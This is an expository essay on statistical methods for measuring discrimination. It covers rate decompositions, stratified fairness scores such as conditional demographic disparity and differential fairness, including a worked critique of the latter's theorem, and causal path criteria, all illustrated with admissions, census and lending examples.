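Demographers had already faced this problem with death rates. A town with many elderly residents can have a high death rate even if its people are healthy for their age, so comparing two towns requires separating the effect of age from everything else. In 1955 Evelyn Kitagawa, who taught sociology and demography at the University of Chicago, published a method for dividing a difference between two rates. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, set out its formula. One part is the difference in the groups' composition, weighted by the average of their rates:

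Σ ½[r(s, man) + r(s, woman)] × [P(s | man) − P(s | woman)].

The other part is the difference in their rates, weighted by the average of their compositions:

Σ ½[P(s | man) + P(s | woman)] × [r(s, man) − r(s, woman)].

Kitagawa's first expression is the explained gap of Žliobaitė and colleagues, so they had arrived at a method more than fifty years old, although they do not cite her. Her second expression shows that their remainder is the average advantage of men within programmes, with each programme weighted by the average of the shares of men and women who apply to it. For the university with equal bias, this is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 10 points.

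Economists usually study wages, which depend on several variables at once, some of them continuous, such as years of experience. This makes it awkward to divide workers into strata. In 1973 Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder separately published a method that uses regression, a technique for estimating how much an outcome changes with each of several variables. Economists fit separate wage equations for men and women, then estimate how much of the gap would remain if the same equation applied to everyone.

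Suppose that men earn £10 an hour plus £1 for each year of experience, and women earn £9 plus 75p for each year. Men have 12 years of experience on average and women have eight. The average man earns £22 and the average woman £15, a gap of £7. With the men's equation as the reference, the four extra years of experience are worth £4, so £4 is explained and £3 is not. With the women's equation as the reference, the four years are worth only £3, and the unexplained part rises to £4. (In practice economists usually work with the logarithm of wages.)

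According to Oaxaca and Sierminska, Kitagawa's method is a special case of the Oaxaca-Blinder method. The two methods give the same result when the outcome has two values, such as admitted or rejected, all the explanatory variables are categorical, and the analyst fits ordinary linear equations and uses the same reference for both. Neither Oaxaca nor Blinder knew of Kitagawa's paper in 1973.

Oaxaca (2007), in *The challenge of measuring labor market discrimination against women*, explains that using the men's wage equation as the norm assumes that employers pay men properly and women too little, while using the women's equation assumes that they pay women properly and men too much. Later versions of the method place the norm somewhere between the two, which divides the unexplained gap into favouritism towards men and discrimination against women. Under the averaged rates, the university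 with equal bias would admit 36% of men and 24% of women. It actually admits 41% and 19%, so five percentage points of the unexplained gap are favouritism and five are discrimination.

The choice of reference group can reverse the sign of the explained part as well as change its size. Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026) show this in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*. They used measurements such as temperature and blood pressure to explain the difference in death rates between men and women in intensive care. Among patients whose heart rate on admission was raised but not extreme, the men's death rate was 3.5 percentage points higher. With women as the reference, the measurements explained 2.1 points of this gap, which suggests that the men arrived in a worse state. With men as the reference, they explained −0.7 points, which suggests that the men arrived in a slightly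 better state.

The negative figure was not statistically distinguishable from zero, so it is weak evidence that the men were in a better state. But a doctor who saw only one of the two analyses could easily draw the wrong conclusion. Quintero and colleagues examined 139 overlapping selections of these patients. With linear regression, the explained or the unexplained part changed sign in 27 of them, though only two of these reversals were counted as statistically significant at the 5% level. Using a more flexible model, a neural network called TabPFN, did not solve the problem. It produced 76 reversals, 19 of them significant. These counts come from a single source of data, so they are little guide to how common reversals are elsewhere.

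Averaging the two answers doesn't solve the problem either, because the average of a positive and a negative figure hides the fact that they have opposite signs. Quintero and colleagues found no consensus among researchers about which reference to use and recommend reporting both. That seems right, at least when nobody can give a specific reason to prefer one.

### What the unexplained part leaves open

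Many economists treat the unexplained part of a wage gap as a measure of discrimination. Others prefer to call it "unexplained" because they worry that it may reflect a relevant variable missing from the equation. Oaxaca replies that a missing variable can just as easily make discrimination look smaller than it is. He adds that economists use the same equations to compare union with non-union wages, and nobody calls that difference "unexplained". He has a point about consistency. But a claim of discrimination, unlike a claim that union members earn more, implies that someone broke the law, so it is reasonable to ask for stronger evidence.

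A missing variable can also distort the explained part. In the previous section's example of physics and history, each department admitted women and men at the same rate, so this method would give an unexplained gap of zero, even though discrimination accounted for 13 of the 19 points in the total gap. The method adds up differences between groups but does not by itself show what caused them.

*Decomposition analysis to identify intervention targets for reducing disparities* (2017) gives a condition for interpreting the explained part causally. After adjusting for the other variables measured earlier, people with different values of the explanatory variable must be comparable in other respects that affect the outcome. The explained part is then the amount by which the gap would shrink if we gave both groups the same distribution of that variable. This condition fails at the physics and history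 university because applicants to physics have stronger academic records than applicants to history. *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023) instead divides the same total gap into direct, indirect and spurious effects, which requires assumptions about what causes what.

Even with complete data, the analyst has to decide which variables to include. Oaxaca's example is occupation. Including it means treating women's and men's different occupations as voluntary and looking for discrimination only within each occupation, while leaving it out means treating the difference in occupations as something that discrimination may have produced. Oaxaca observes that the choice of method and variables arguably defines what the analyst means by discrimination, and that it is hard to tell from data on the whole labour market how much of the difference in occupations reflects preference rather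 than constraint.

### Husbands, wives and income

Žliobaitė and colleagues show how much depends on this choice. They took a sample of 15,696 people from the Adult dataset, which comes from the 1994 census and records whether Americans had a high or a low income. It is a standard test in this field. Waller, Rodrigues and Cocarascu (2023), in *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems*, reviewed 33 methods for reducing bias and found that researchers had tried 32 of them on this dataset. Žliobaitė and colleagues calculated the gap between women and men in the rate of high incomes, then used each of the other 12 variables in turn to explain the gap.

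Race explained none of the gap, since women and men are about equally common in every race. Education, occupation and native country explained little. Age and weekly working hours explained some of the gap. Men worked an average of 42.4 hours a week and women 36.4. Žliobaitė and colleagues regard age and hours as valid reasons for a difference in income.

The variables that explained the most were marital status and "relationship", which records, among other things, whether someone is a husband or a wife. Relationship explains the gap well statistically because it is closely associated with both sex and income. But, as noted in the first section, no gap between the sexes can appear among husbands or wives, even if employers pay wives less because they are women.

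Marriage may well affect income in its own right, for example because many wives work fewer hours to look after children. But hours of work could then explain that part of the gap without also hiding unequal pay for equal hours. Žliobaitė and colleagues leave it to lawyers to decide whether relationship is an acceptable justification, though they judge that its values "clearly capture the gender information".

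They repeated the exercise with 60,420 people from the Dutch census of 2001. The outcome was whether someone worked in a high-income or low-income profession. The explanatory variables made much less difference here, because many of them were only weakly associated with sex. Level of education, age and economic activity explained some of the gap.

Excluding variables that are too closely associated with sex requires a cut-off, and no cut-off can separate good reasons for paying someone less from bad ones. Žliobaitė and colleagues do something like this when they combine several explanatory variables. With enough variables, each person would have a unique combination of values and there would be nobody to compare them with, so they use a computer to sort similar people into between five and 16 groups. They leave relationship, marital status and occupation out of the sorting because these are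 so highly correlated with sex. Yet earlier in the same paper, they list occupation among the variables that are only weakly related to sex. In the example of the two programmes, they also accept choice of programme as an explanation, although it is strongly associated with sex.

This is why Žliobaitė and colleagues leave the choice of explanatory variable to the law or to experts. *Quantifying explainable discrimination and removing illegal discrimination in automated decision making* (2013), the extended version of their paper, uses education as its main example. According to that version, if a larger share of male than female applicants for a job are highly educated, selecting on education is neither undesirable nor illegal, even though it results in more men being hired. This is plausible if the job requires that education, but the calculation would give the same result if it did not.

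Žliobaitė and colleagues also assume that all the unacceptable discrimination in past decisions was direct, meaning that decision-makers responded to a person's sex itself and not to a substitute for it. Suppose a university had set a higher standard for medicine because many women applied there. The formula would count the effect of that standard as explained, because it also applied to the men who chose medicine. The size of the explained part is therefore no evidence that the explanation is legitimate. In the Adult data, the variable that explains the most records whether someone is a husband or a wife, which reveals the sex of married people.

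## Should strata be averaged, or should the worst one set the score?

An auditor who compares groups within strata gets one gap per stratum, which means two at the imaginary university and 85 at Berkeley. Judges, regulators and programmers usually want a single number. Ghassemi, Mishler and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport*, observe that any existing measure of disparity can be used within a stratum, but that combining the results needs care, and they knew of no earlier work on how to do it. Other researchers had already combined them, however, some by averaging the strata and others by letting the worst stratum set the score.

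### Averaging the strata

*Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2020) recommends an average, called conditional demographic disparity, as standard statistical evidence in European discrimination cases about automated decisions. Its legal argument starts from *Seymour-Smith*, a case about a British rule that let employees complain of unfair dismissal only after two years in a job. The European Court of Justice wrote that it was best to compare the proportions of men who could and could not satisfy the rule with the same proportions for women. In that case, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women could satisfy it, and the Court thought the difference too small to count as indirect discrimination.

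The Court has often ignored its own advice and looked only at the people a rule harms. Wachter and colleagues derive from these judgments a test they call negative dominance, under which a rule is suspect if the protected group makes up more than half of those it harms and less than half of those it benefits. The test works tolerably for women, who are about half the population, but badly for minorities. Suppose a company with 100 white and ten black employees adopts a rule that harms all ten black employees. The rule would pass the test if it also harmed ten white employees.

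They therefore prefer to ask whether a group's share of the people harmed is larger than its share of the people who benefit, and to ask this within strata. For women applying to a university, the averaged measure is

CDD = Σ (n(s) / n) × [P(woman | rejected, s) − P(woman | admitted, s)],

where n(s) is the number of applicants in stratum s and n is the total number. A positive score means that women are over-represented among the rejected.

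In the earlier example of the university that favours men in both programmes, women are 680 of the 830 people medicine rejects (81.9%) and 120 of the 170 it admits (70.6%), so medicine scores 0.11. In computer science, women are 130 of the 570 rejected (22.8%) and 70 of the 430 admitted (16.3%), which gives 0.07. The programmes have equal numbers of applicants, so the average is 0.09. If the two programmes were pooled, the score would be 0.26.

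Wachter and colleagues apply the measure to Berkeley's six largest departments. Women were 46% of the rejected applicants and 32% of the admitted ones. When the departments' percentages are averaged, weighted by size, the figures are 40% and 42%, so a score of 0.14 against women becomes one of 0.02 in their favour. Wachter and colleagues propose no threshold and would leave judges to decide which variables to condition on and how large a disparity is unlawful.

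The size of the score is harder to interpret than it looks. Both programmes in the example admit men at a rate ten percentage points higher than women, yet medicine's score is nearly twice that of computer science. If *w* is the proportion of women among a stratum's applicants and *r* its overall admission rate, the stratum's score equals

w(1 − w) × (men's rate − women's rate) / [r(1 − r)].

The score therefore depends on how selective the programme is and how many women apply, as well as on how differently the programme treats them. With the percentages in *Seymour-Smith*, the score would be 0.11 in a workforce that is half women but 0.04 in one that is 10% women. The Court had warned against counting the people affected because the count depends on how many men and women are employed. Wachter and colleagues object to negative dominance because it protects small groups less, but the size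 of their own measure has the same fault, though its sign does not. A plain difference in admission rates would fit the Court's wording better.

Auditing software has nevertheless adopted the measure. AWS's *Conditional Demographic Disparity (CDD)* describes it as part of SageMaker Clarify, Amazon's tool for finding bias in data. Clarify can also calculate the measure from a model's predictions. AWS closed the tool to new customers in mid-2026, but existing customers can still use it.

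Toolkits can use the same name for different formulas. AIF360, another fairness toolkit, documents a function called "conditional demographic disparity" that takes a protected attribute but has no separate argument for an explanatory variable. Its documented formula averages over the groups rather than over strata. With two groups of equal size, one group's score is always the negative of the other's, so the average is zero however the university treats them.

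### Biases that cancel

Any average of positive and negative differences can be close to zero even when the individual differences are large. *An exploration of algorithmic discrimination in data and classification* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with 125 employees, in which 20% of women and 20% of men have high incomes. In one sector, 9 of 29 women and 3 of 33 men have high incomes. In the other, 1 of 21 women and 12 of 42 men do. Women are 22 percentage points ahead in the first sector and 24 points behind in the second. Weighted by sector size, the average difference is about −1 point, and conditional demographic disparity is also close to zero, at −0.01. The same problem arises with Bickel and colleagues' departments of "machismatics" and "social warfare".

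One remedy is to ignore the direction of each gap and average only the sizes. Ghassemi and colleagues generalise this by measuring the distance between the groups in each stratum, raising it to a power *p*, taking a weighted average, and then taking the *p*th root. With *p* = 1, the result is the weighted average of the distances. As *p* grows, large gaps count for more, and the result approaches the largest gap in any stratum. For the difference in admission rates in Berkeley's six departments, weighted by number of applicants, the result is 6.4 percentage points with *p* = 1 and 9.6 with *p* = 2, and it approaches 20 points, the gap in department A, as *p* grows. Intermediate values of *p* therefore give scores between the average and the worst case.

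Averaging also requires a choice of weights. Ghassemi and colleagues try weighting all strata equally, weighting them by size, and weighting them by the average of the two groups' shares in each stratum. They include the last so that the larger group does not dominate. Kitagawa's formula uses the same weights for the unexplained part of a gap, and the choice matters as much here as it did in that formula. At the university biased only in computer science, the average gap is four, ten or 16 points, depending on the weights.

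A drawback of ignoring direction is that differences due to chance no longer cancel either. A fair university with many small programmes will have a positive score just because no programme admits women and men at exactly the same rate every year.

### The worst stratum

Foulds and colleagues proposed the main worst-case score, and Islam, Keya and colleagues (2023), in *Differential Fairness*, developed it further. They adapted it from differential privacy, a standard that limits how much the output of a computation can depend on any one person's data. Without strata, a decision process is ε-differentially fair if, for every outcome *y* and every pair of groups *a* and *a′*,

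e^(−ε) ≤ P(Ŷ = y | A = a) / P(Ŷ = y | A = a′) ≤ e^ε.

The score is the smallest ε for which this holds, or equivalently the largest natural logarithm of the ratio between two groups' probabilities of the same outcome. A score of zero means parity. The full definition requires the condition to hold across a set of distributions that might plausibly have produced the data, but with a single table of admissions one can use the observed rates.

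Differential fairness was partly inspired by the 80% rule, an American legal guideline that treats a selection procedure as suspect if one group's success rate is less than four-fifths of another's. For the favourable outcome, a ratio below four-fifths corresponds to an ε above −ln 0.8, or about 0.22. Differential fairness replaces the fixed threshold with a sliding scale, and it also covers the unfavourable outcome and many groups at once, such as every combination of race and gender.

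Including the unfavourable outcome can make a large difference. In the imaginary university adapted from the kidney stone data, the admission rates for applicants of the first race were 93% for gender A and 87% for gender B, a log ratio of only 0.07. Their rejection rates were 7% and 13%, a log ratio of 0.66. The same gap in percentage points produces a larger ratio when the outcome is rarer, whether that outcome is admission or rejection.

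Differential fairness with confounders applies the same condition in every stratum and takes the largest ε as the score. Foulds and colleagues suggest the decision to apply to a particular university and the choice of department as examples of confounders, though in the stricter vocabulary both are mediators. At the biased university, medicine admits 25% of men and 15% of women, so its ε is ln(25/15), or 0.51. For computer science, ε is ln(45/35), or 0.25, so the university's score is medicine's 0.51.

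| | Medicine | Computer science | Strata combined | Whole university, ignoring strata |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment: demographic disparity | 0 | 0 | 0 (average) | 0.14 |
| Equal treatment: ε | 0 | 0 | 0 (worst) | 0.41 |
| Bias in both programmes: demographic disparity | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 (average) | 0.26 |
| Bias in both programmes: ε | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.51 (worst) | 0.77 |

When the worst stratum sets the score, biases in opposite directions cannot cancel. In Liu and colleagues' example, men in the second sector are six times as likely as women to have a high income, so the score is ln 6, or 1.79, although the overall gap is zero. But the score doesn't show which group a gap favours. Among Berkeley's six largest departments, the worst is department A, where ε is 0.77 because it rejected 38% of the men and only 18% of the women. Someone who knew only the score, and that it came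 from an inquiry into bias against women, would naturally but wrongly assume that the gap favoured men.

Kanubala and Valera found a related limitation in *On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness*, where they generated data with known biases for 10,000 imaginary loan applicants. Differential fairness and similar scores rose both when race and gender each lowered an applicant's chances separately and when only a particular combination of the two did. The scores therefore could not be used to tell which kind of bias had produced a disparity.

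### Does the worst stratum limit the overall gap?

Foulds et al. and Islam et al. both state a theorem about the worst-case score. If a process is ε-differentially fair in every stratum, it is also ε-differentially fair overall. A university could then check its departments one at a time and be sure that its overall admissions were no more unequal than those of its worst department. Both teams add that the theorem holds even when there is a Simpson's reversal.

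The theorem is false. The university that treats the sexes alike has an ε of zero in both programmes, but it admits 36% of men and 24% of women, so its overall ε is ln(36/24), or 0.41. The biased university is another counterexample, since its ε is 0.51 in its worst programme and 0.77 overall.

Real data can violate the theorem too. Among Berkeley's five large departments other than A, the worst is F, with an ε of 0.18. Together these five admitted 37% of the men and 27% of the women, which gives an overall ε of 0.30. With department A included, the theorem's inequality holds (0.38 overall against 0.77 in the worst department), but only because A admitted women at a much higher rate than men.

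The mistake is in the second step of the proof. The proof correctly starts by writing each group's overall rate as a weighted average over strata. For admission at the equal-treatment university, the ratio of women's rate to men's is

(0.2 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 0.24 / 0.36.

The proof then divides each term in the numerator and denominator by the men's admission rate in that stratum. This removes the admission rates and leaves (0.8 + 0.2) / (0.2 + 0.8), which is 1. Dividing the whole numerator and denominator by the same number would preserve the fraction's value, but the proof divides the medicine terms by 0.2 and the computer science terms by 0.4, which changes it. The 2023 paper repeats the earlier paper's proof, including this step.

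The conclusion does hold in two special cases. If both groups are spread over the strata in the same proportions, their overall rates are averages with the same weights, so the ratio of those rates can't exceed the largest ratio in any stratum. The same is true if one group has the same rate in every stratum. But the explanatory variable explains none of the gap in the first case, and none in the second when that group's rates are the reference. The theorem therefore fails in the situations where one would want to adjust for a confounder.

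A weaker bound is correct. Let ε be the worst score in any stratum, and let λ be the largest absolute value of ln[P(s | man) / P(s | woman)] over all strata, which measures how differently the sexes are distributed. Then, for any outcome *y*,

P(y | man) = Σ P(y | man, s) × P(s | man)

≤ Σ e^ε × P(y | woman, s) × e^λ × P(s | woman)

= e^(ε + λ) × P(y | woman).

The same argument works with the sexes swapped, so the overall score is at most ε + λ. With more than two groups, λ is the largest value for any pair. In both examples, the share of one sex that applies to each programme is four times the share of the other, so λ is ln 4, or 1.39. The bound is 1.39 for the equal-treatment university, whose overall score is 0.41, and 1.90 for the biased one, whose overall score is 0.77.

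This bound is loose, but ε and λ alone don't give a tighter one. If computer science admitted nearly everyone and medicine almost nobody, the equal-treatment university would admit nearly 80% of men and 20% of women, and its overall ε would be close to 1.39.

If we also know the admission rates, we can often find a tighter bound. The overall score cannot exceed ε plus the log ratio of the highest to the lowest rate that one group faces across the strata, using whichever outcome, admission or rejection, gives the larger ratio. For the equal-treatment university, this bound is ln(40/20), or 0.69. Both bounds reflect the arithmetic of the first example. The overall gap can exceed the worst stratum's gap only if the groups apply to different places and those places also differ in how hard they are to enter.

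The error matters because Foulds, Islam and their colleagues use the theorem to extend two guarantees from the departments to the university. The economic guarantee is that no group's expected benefit is more than e^ε times another's. The privacy guarantee is that someone who learns the outcome of an application can infer little about the applicant's group. At the equal-treatment university, a stratum score of zero would imply that admission reveals nothing about sex, but it does reveal something, because men are half the applicants and 60% of the entrants. The guarantees hold within each programme, where an observer who already knows the programme learns nothing more about sex from the decision, but they do not carry over to the university as a whole.

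A similar theorem in the same papers is correct. If a process is ε-differentially fair for every combination of gender and race, it is ε-differentially fair for gender alone. This holds because the score for combinations compares every cell with every other cell, including women of one race with men of another, and an average lies between the highest and lowest values. The score with confounders never compares women in medicine with men in computer science. If it did, the biased university's score would be ln(45/15), or 1.10, which exceeds its overall score of 0.77. But then the university would score worse because one programme is harder to enter than the other, which conditioning on programme was meant to prevent.

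### Very small strata

The worst stratum is often just the smallest. Liu and colleagues measured disparity in four datasets as the difference in rates between a protected group and everyone else. In one dataset, COMPAS, a system used in American courts, had predicted the risk of reoffending for 4,744 defendants. The average disparity in high-risk predictions for black defendants was 0.094. The worst stratum had a disparity of 0.778, but it contained only 11 people. COMPAS predicted that seven of the nine black defendants would reoffend, and neither of the other two. In a German credit dataset, a stratum of five people had a disparity of 1, the highest possible.

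Such results are weak evidence. If someone had assigned the seven predictions of reoffending to the 11 defendants at random, there would be about an 11% chance that neither non-black defendant received one. For the five German borrowers, chance would produce the maximum score 10% of the time. An auditor who checks dozens of strata this small should expect several extreme scores.

The problem persists in strata of moderate size. A fair university might have 20 programmes, each with 50 female and 50 male applicants who all have a 20% chance of admission. In more than 99% of years, at least one programme's ε would exceed 0.51, the score of the biased medicine programme. But the difference in admission rates between women and men, averaged over all 20 programmes, would nearly always be within four percentage points of zero. Wachter and colleagues recommend aggregating for this reason, and warn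 that searching every combination of attributes will make unbiased systems look biased.

Protecting many groups at once leaves even fewer people in each group within a stratum. Islam and colleagues expect typical uses to involve between four and 32 intersecting groups. Dividing Berkeley's 12,763 applications among 32 groups in each of 85 departments would have produced 2,720 cells, with fewer than five applications in each on average.

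If an outcome never occurs in one group but does occur in another, ε is infinite. This is the case for the 11 defendants, because COMPAS predicted reoffending for seven of the black defendants and for neither of the others. Islam and colleagues deal with this by smoothing. They add a small number α to the count of each outcome in each group, as if they had seen a few extra people. With two outcomes, a group's estimated rate becomes

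(number with the outcome + α) / (number in the group + 2α).

For the 11 defendants, this gives an ε of 2.8 if α is 0.1, 1.1 if α is 1, and 0.28 if α is 10. With so few people, ε depends more on the analyst's choice of α than on the data.

Smoothing can also create a gap where there was none. Suppose a programme admits 100 of 1,000 men and one of ten women, which is 10% of each. With α = 1, the estimated rates are 10.1% for men and 16.7% for women, and ε rises from zero to 0.50. The added counts pull both rates towards 50%, but the smaller group's rate moves much further. Pulling both rates towards the stratum's overall rate would be more sensible, although it would make a small stratum with real bias look fairer than it is.

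### Strata with only one group

Women and men can't be compared in a stratum that contains only one of the two groups. Ghassemi and colleagues define parity only for strata where both groups are present, and Islam and colleagues compare only the groups that are present. Liu and colleagues give single-group strata a score of zero and include them in the average, which counts these strata as fair even though they provide no evidence of fairness.

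This affects one of their main findings, that the average disparity fell as they used more explanatory attributes. They consider this reasonable, because more attributes can justify more of the difference. But more attributes also produce more strata with only one group, all of which score zero. Their German dataset has 1,000 people and 18 explanatory attributes with two values each, which allow 262,144 combinations. If every person had a unique combination, the average would be zero, even if the bank had rejected every foreigner because they were foreign. The fall in the score may therefore reflect legitimate explanations, a shortage of comparable people, or both. An auditor could help to separate these by reporting what share of each group is in strata that contain both groups.

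The corrected bound is better in this respect. If only women apply to a programme, λ is infinite, so the bound places no limit on the overall gap, which is right when the groups are completely separated.

### When a small stratum matters

Averages have the opposite weakness, because they can hide a large disparity in a small stratum. Suppose one department receives 100 of a university's 10,000 applications, 50 from men and 50 from women, and admits 30 of the men and none of the women. All the other departments treat the sexes equally. The department adds only 0.007 to the university's conditional demographic disparity, and 0.6 percentage points to the average difference in admission rates. Yet a fair department would almost never produce such a result, and the 50 women have a serious complaint even if every other department is fair.

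Whether to combine strata depends partly on who makes the decisions. If separate committees run the departments, each can discriminate independently, so someone should examine each one. The EU's pay-transparency rules similarly look for gaps of 5% within individual categories of workers. If a single lender applies one rule to everyone and the strata are narrow income bands, a large gap in one band and none in its neighbours is more likely to be due to chance, so pooling the bands makes sense. Wachter and colleagues allow an exception when there was convincing reason to suspect bias in a particular stratum before anyone looked at the figures. Testing that stratum alone keeps noise in the others from hiding evidence of bias.

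Bickel and colleagues used both approaches at Berkeley. They tested each department, corrected for the number of tests, and also added up the results for the whole campus. Their method still works when there are too many departments to discuss individually, and it avoids both the cancellation between strata that an average permits and the false alarms that an uncorrected maximum produces. The results can't be reported as a single number, but a list of strata with the counts for each group would let a court or regulator check any score calculated from it.

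## When is a causal path from group to decision acceptable?

Comparing groups within strata requires choosing the strata, and causal criteria make that choice explicit. A modeller draws a diagram of how group membership could influence a decision, marks some of the paths as acceptable, and checks whether group membership influences the decision through any of the others.

Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) proposed two such criteria in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*. They use the kind of diagram introduced in the first section, with arrows from causes to effects. A directed path is a chain of arrows pointing the same way, such as sex → programme → admission, and a variable blocks a path if it lies between the path's two ends.

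### Resolving variables and proxies

A resolving variable is one that the protected attribute influences in a way the modeller accepts as non-discriminatory. Choice of department at Berkeley is the standard example. A decision exhibits *unresolved discrimination* if any directed path from the protected attribute reaches it without passing through a resolving variable. If department is the only resolving variable, the path sex → department → admission is acceptable, but a direct arrow from sex to admission is not.

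A proxy variable is one that the protected attribute influences and that, in the modeller's view, should not affect the decision. Kilbertus and colleagues mention names, visual features and the languages people speak at home. A decision exhibits *potential proxy discrimination* if a directed path from the protected attribute reaches it through a proxy. The discrimination is only potential because influences along different paths may cancel. To define actual *proxy discrimination*, Kilbertus and colleagues imagine an intervention, written do(P = p), which gives everyone the value p of the proxy P regardless of what normally determines it. A predictor R is free of proxy discrimination if

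P(R | do(P = p)) = P(R | do(P = p′))

for all values p and p′. If the proxy is a person's name, this means that giving everyone a different name would not change the distribution of predictions.

The two criteria disagree about variables that nobody has labelled as resolving variables or proxies. From the sceptical viewpoint, every path from the protected attribute is suspect unless a resolving variable blocks it, whereas from the benevolent viewpoint, every path is acceptable unless it passes through a proxy. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) includes a diagram in which sex influences hiring through education, through hobbies and directly. If education is a resolving variable and hobbies have no label, only the sceptic objects to the path through hobbies.

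| Path from sex to decision | Sceptical viewpoint | Benevolent viewpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Only through a resolving variable | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Only through a proxy | Suspect | Suspect |
| Only through an unlabelled variable | Suspect | Acceptable |
| Direct | Suspect | Acceptable |

Despite what the last row seems to permit, the benevolent criterion can rule out open discrimination, but only if the modeller lists an applicant's recorded sex among the proxies. This is because Kilbertus and colleagues distinguish the protected attribute from its observable signs, and an employer can respond only to the signs.

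In effect, the two viewpoints differ over the burden of proof. A sceptic who lists too few resolving variables will condemn harmless influences, and a benevolent modeller who lists too few proxies will overlook harmful ones. Kilbertus and colleagues defend the benevolent viewpoint by arguing that a protected attribute can affect people's lives in many ways, and that prohibiting all but a few may be too restrictive.

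With no resolving variables, the sceptical criterion is a causal version of statistical parity. The two conditions differ slightly because the group and the decision could still be associated through a common cause. If the only resolving variable is the outcome the decision is meant to predict, the criterion is a causal version of equalised odds.

### The same data and opposite verdicts

Kilbertus and colleagues prove that, in general, we cannot tell from data alone whether a predictor exhibits unresolved discrimination, even when the modeller has already chosen the resolving variables and the predictor is the best possible. Their proof uses two diagrams that generate identical data.

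Suppose a lender wants to predict Y, which is 1 for borrowers who repay and −1 for those who don't. It knows each borrower's group A, which is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and two numerical features, X₁ and X₂. It regards X₁ as a resolving variable.

In the first diagram, the group influences X₁, and X₁ determines the chance of repayment, which is 1/(1 + e^(−2X₁)). In group 1, X₁ is centred on 2 for 88% of borrowers and on 0 for 12%. In group −1, it is centred on −2 for 88% and on 0 for 12%. The other feature, X₂, is X₁ − A.

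In the second diagram, the group influences repayment directly, so that 88% of group 1 and 12% of group −1 repay. Repayment then influences X₂, which is centred on 1 for those who repay and on −1 for those who don't. Finally, X₁ is the sum of X₂ and A. (All the features vary around their centres with a standard deviation of 1.)

Both processes produce the same joint distribution of A, Y, X₁ and X₂. In both, a borrower with X₁ = 0.5 has a 73% chance of repaying, regardless of group, and the lender cannot improve on X₁ as a score. In the first diagram, the lender takes the score from X₁, so every path from group to score passes through the resolving variable. In the second, the useful information is in A and X₂, which the lender adds to get the score. One path runs directly from A to the score and another runs through repayment and X₂, and neither passes through X₁. The score exhibits unresolved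 discrimination in the second diagram but not in the first, and no statistic can show which diagram is correct.

The theorem also applies to the best predictor that satisfies equalised odds, which is X₂ in both diagrams. If repayment is the resolving variable, X₂ is acceptable in the second diagram but not in the first.

In the second diagram, the lender could use X₁ directly instead of adding A and X₂. All its scores would stay the same, but every path would pass through X₁, and the discrimination would count as resolved. The verdict therefore depends on how the lender calculates the scores as well as on the scores themselves, which seems to be a weakness in the definition.

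The two diagrams produce the same data only because their numbers balance exactly. Statisticians often assume that such coincidences don't occur, an assumption they call faithfulness, and it sometimes lets them detect unresolved discrimination from data. Kilbertus and colleagues reply that exact balances arise naturally when people design predictors, because designers cancel influences on purpose. That is true of the predictor, but the balance in this example is among the borrowers' features, which the lender need not have designed. The better reply is probably that we can't distinguish an exact balance from a near one with a limited sample.

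### Removing the influence of a proxy

Given a diagram and its equations, Kilbertus and colleagues show how to remove a proxy's influence. Suppose an employer gives each applicant an interview mark X, and interviewers mark people down for a foreign accent that has no bearing on the job. Let A be 1 for members of a minority and 0 for everyone else, and let P be the strength of the accent:

P = 2 + 3A + noise

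X = 80 − 4A − 2P + noise.

The minority has an average accent of 5 and an average mark of 66, while the majority has an average accent of 2 and an average mark of 76. Accents account for six points of the ten-point gap, and other causes, such as schooling, account for four. The employer wants a score of the form R = λ_P P + λ_X X. Leaving out the accent by setting λ_P to zero would not be enough, because the interview mark already includes a penalty for it. The procedure has four steps.

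1. Intervene on the proxy, replacing the equation for accent with P = p.
2. Substitute the equation for the mark into the score, which gives R = (λ_P − 2λ_X)p + λ_X(80 − 4A + noise).
3. Require that the score not depend on p. This means that λ_P = 2λ_X.
4. Use past data to choose the best value of λ_X in the resulting score, R = λ_X(X + 2P).

The employer adds back the two marks that interviewers deducted for each point of accent, so the corrected mark is X + 2P. The gap in corrected marks is four marks. From the benevolent viewpoint, this remaining gap is acceptable because it doesn't arise through the proxy.

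To do this, the employer has to know that each point of accent lowers an applicant's marks by two. Kilbertus and colleagues warn against estimating this by regressing marks on accents alone, because group membership affects both. If the groups are equally large and the variance of the noise in accents is 0.75, that regression puts the penalty at three marks per point. The employer would then overcorrect, so a stronger accent would raise an applicant's score. Including group membership in the regression gives the right answer here, so the employer needs a record of who belongs to the minority.

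Removing unresolved discrimination is harder. With the same equations, P could instead be relevant experience, which the employer accepts as a resolving variable. The employer then has to remove the four-point penalty that bypasses experience. If the score can't depend directly on A, the only general way to do this is to ignore the interview, which also discards the acceptable influence of experience on the mark. If the score can depend on A, the employer can add four points to every minority applicant's mark. So a rule may have to use the protected attribute to cancel its influence.

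### Correcting a variable without discarding it

It makes sense to ignore an accent that is irrelevant to the job. Many other variables are relevant but distorted, such as a reference from someone who underrates women. Path-specific criteria are designed for these cases, since they label individual paths, rather than whole variables, as fair or unfair.

They build on a stricter idea. According to Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, a prediction is fair to an individual if it would have been the same had that person belonged to another group:

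P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a).

Here X is what we observe about the person, U stands for their unobserved background characteristics, and the subscript A←a′ means that we change the person's group to a′. To apply the definition, we infer U from the observed facts, change the group, and recalculate everything that depends on it.

This condition treats the whole influence of the protected attribute as unfair. In a supplement, Kusner and colleagues relax it for a case modelled on Berkeley. The modeller lists the unfair paths, and variables that lie on none of them keep their actual values when the group changes. If the path through choice of course is fair, the question about a woman who applied to English is whether the university would have treated her the same as a man who also applied to English. Kusner and colleagues accept that path if the applicant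 controlled the choice. But the same diagram is also compatible with a point the same four authors stressed a year later in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*, that nobody chooses the society whose expectations shape such choices.
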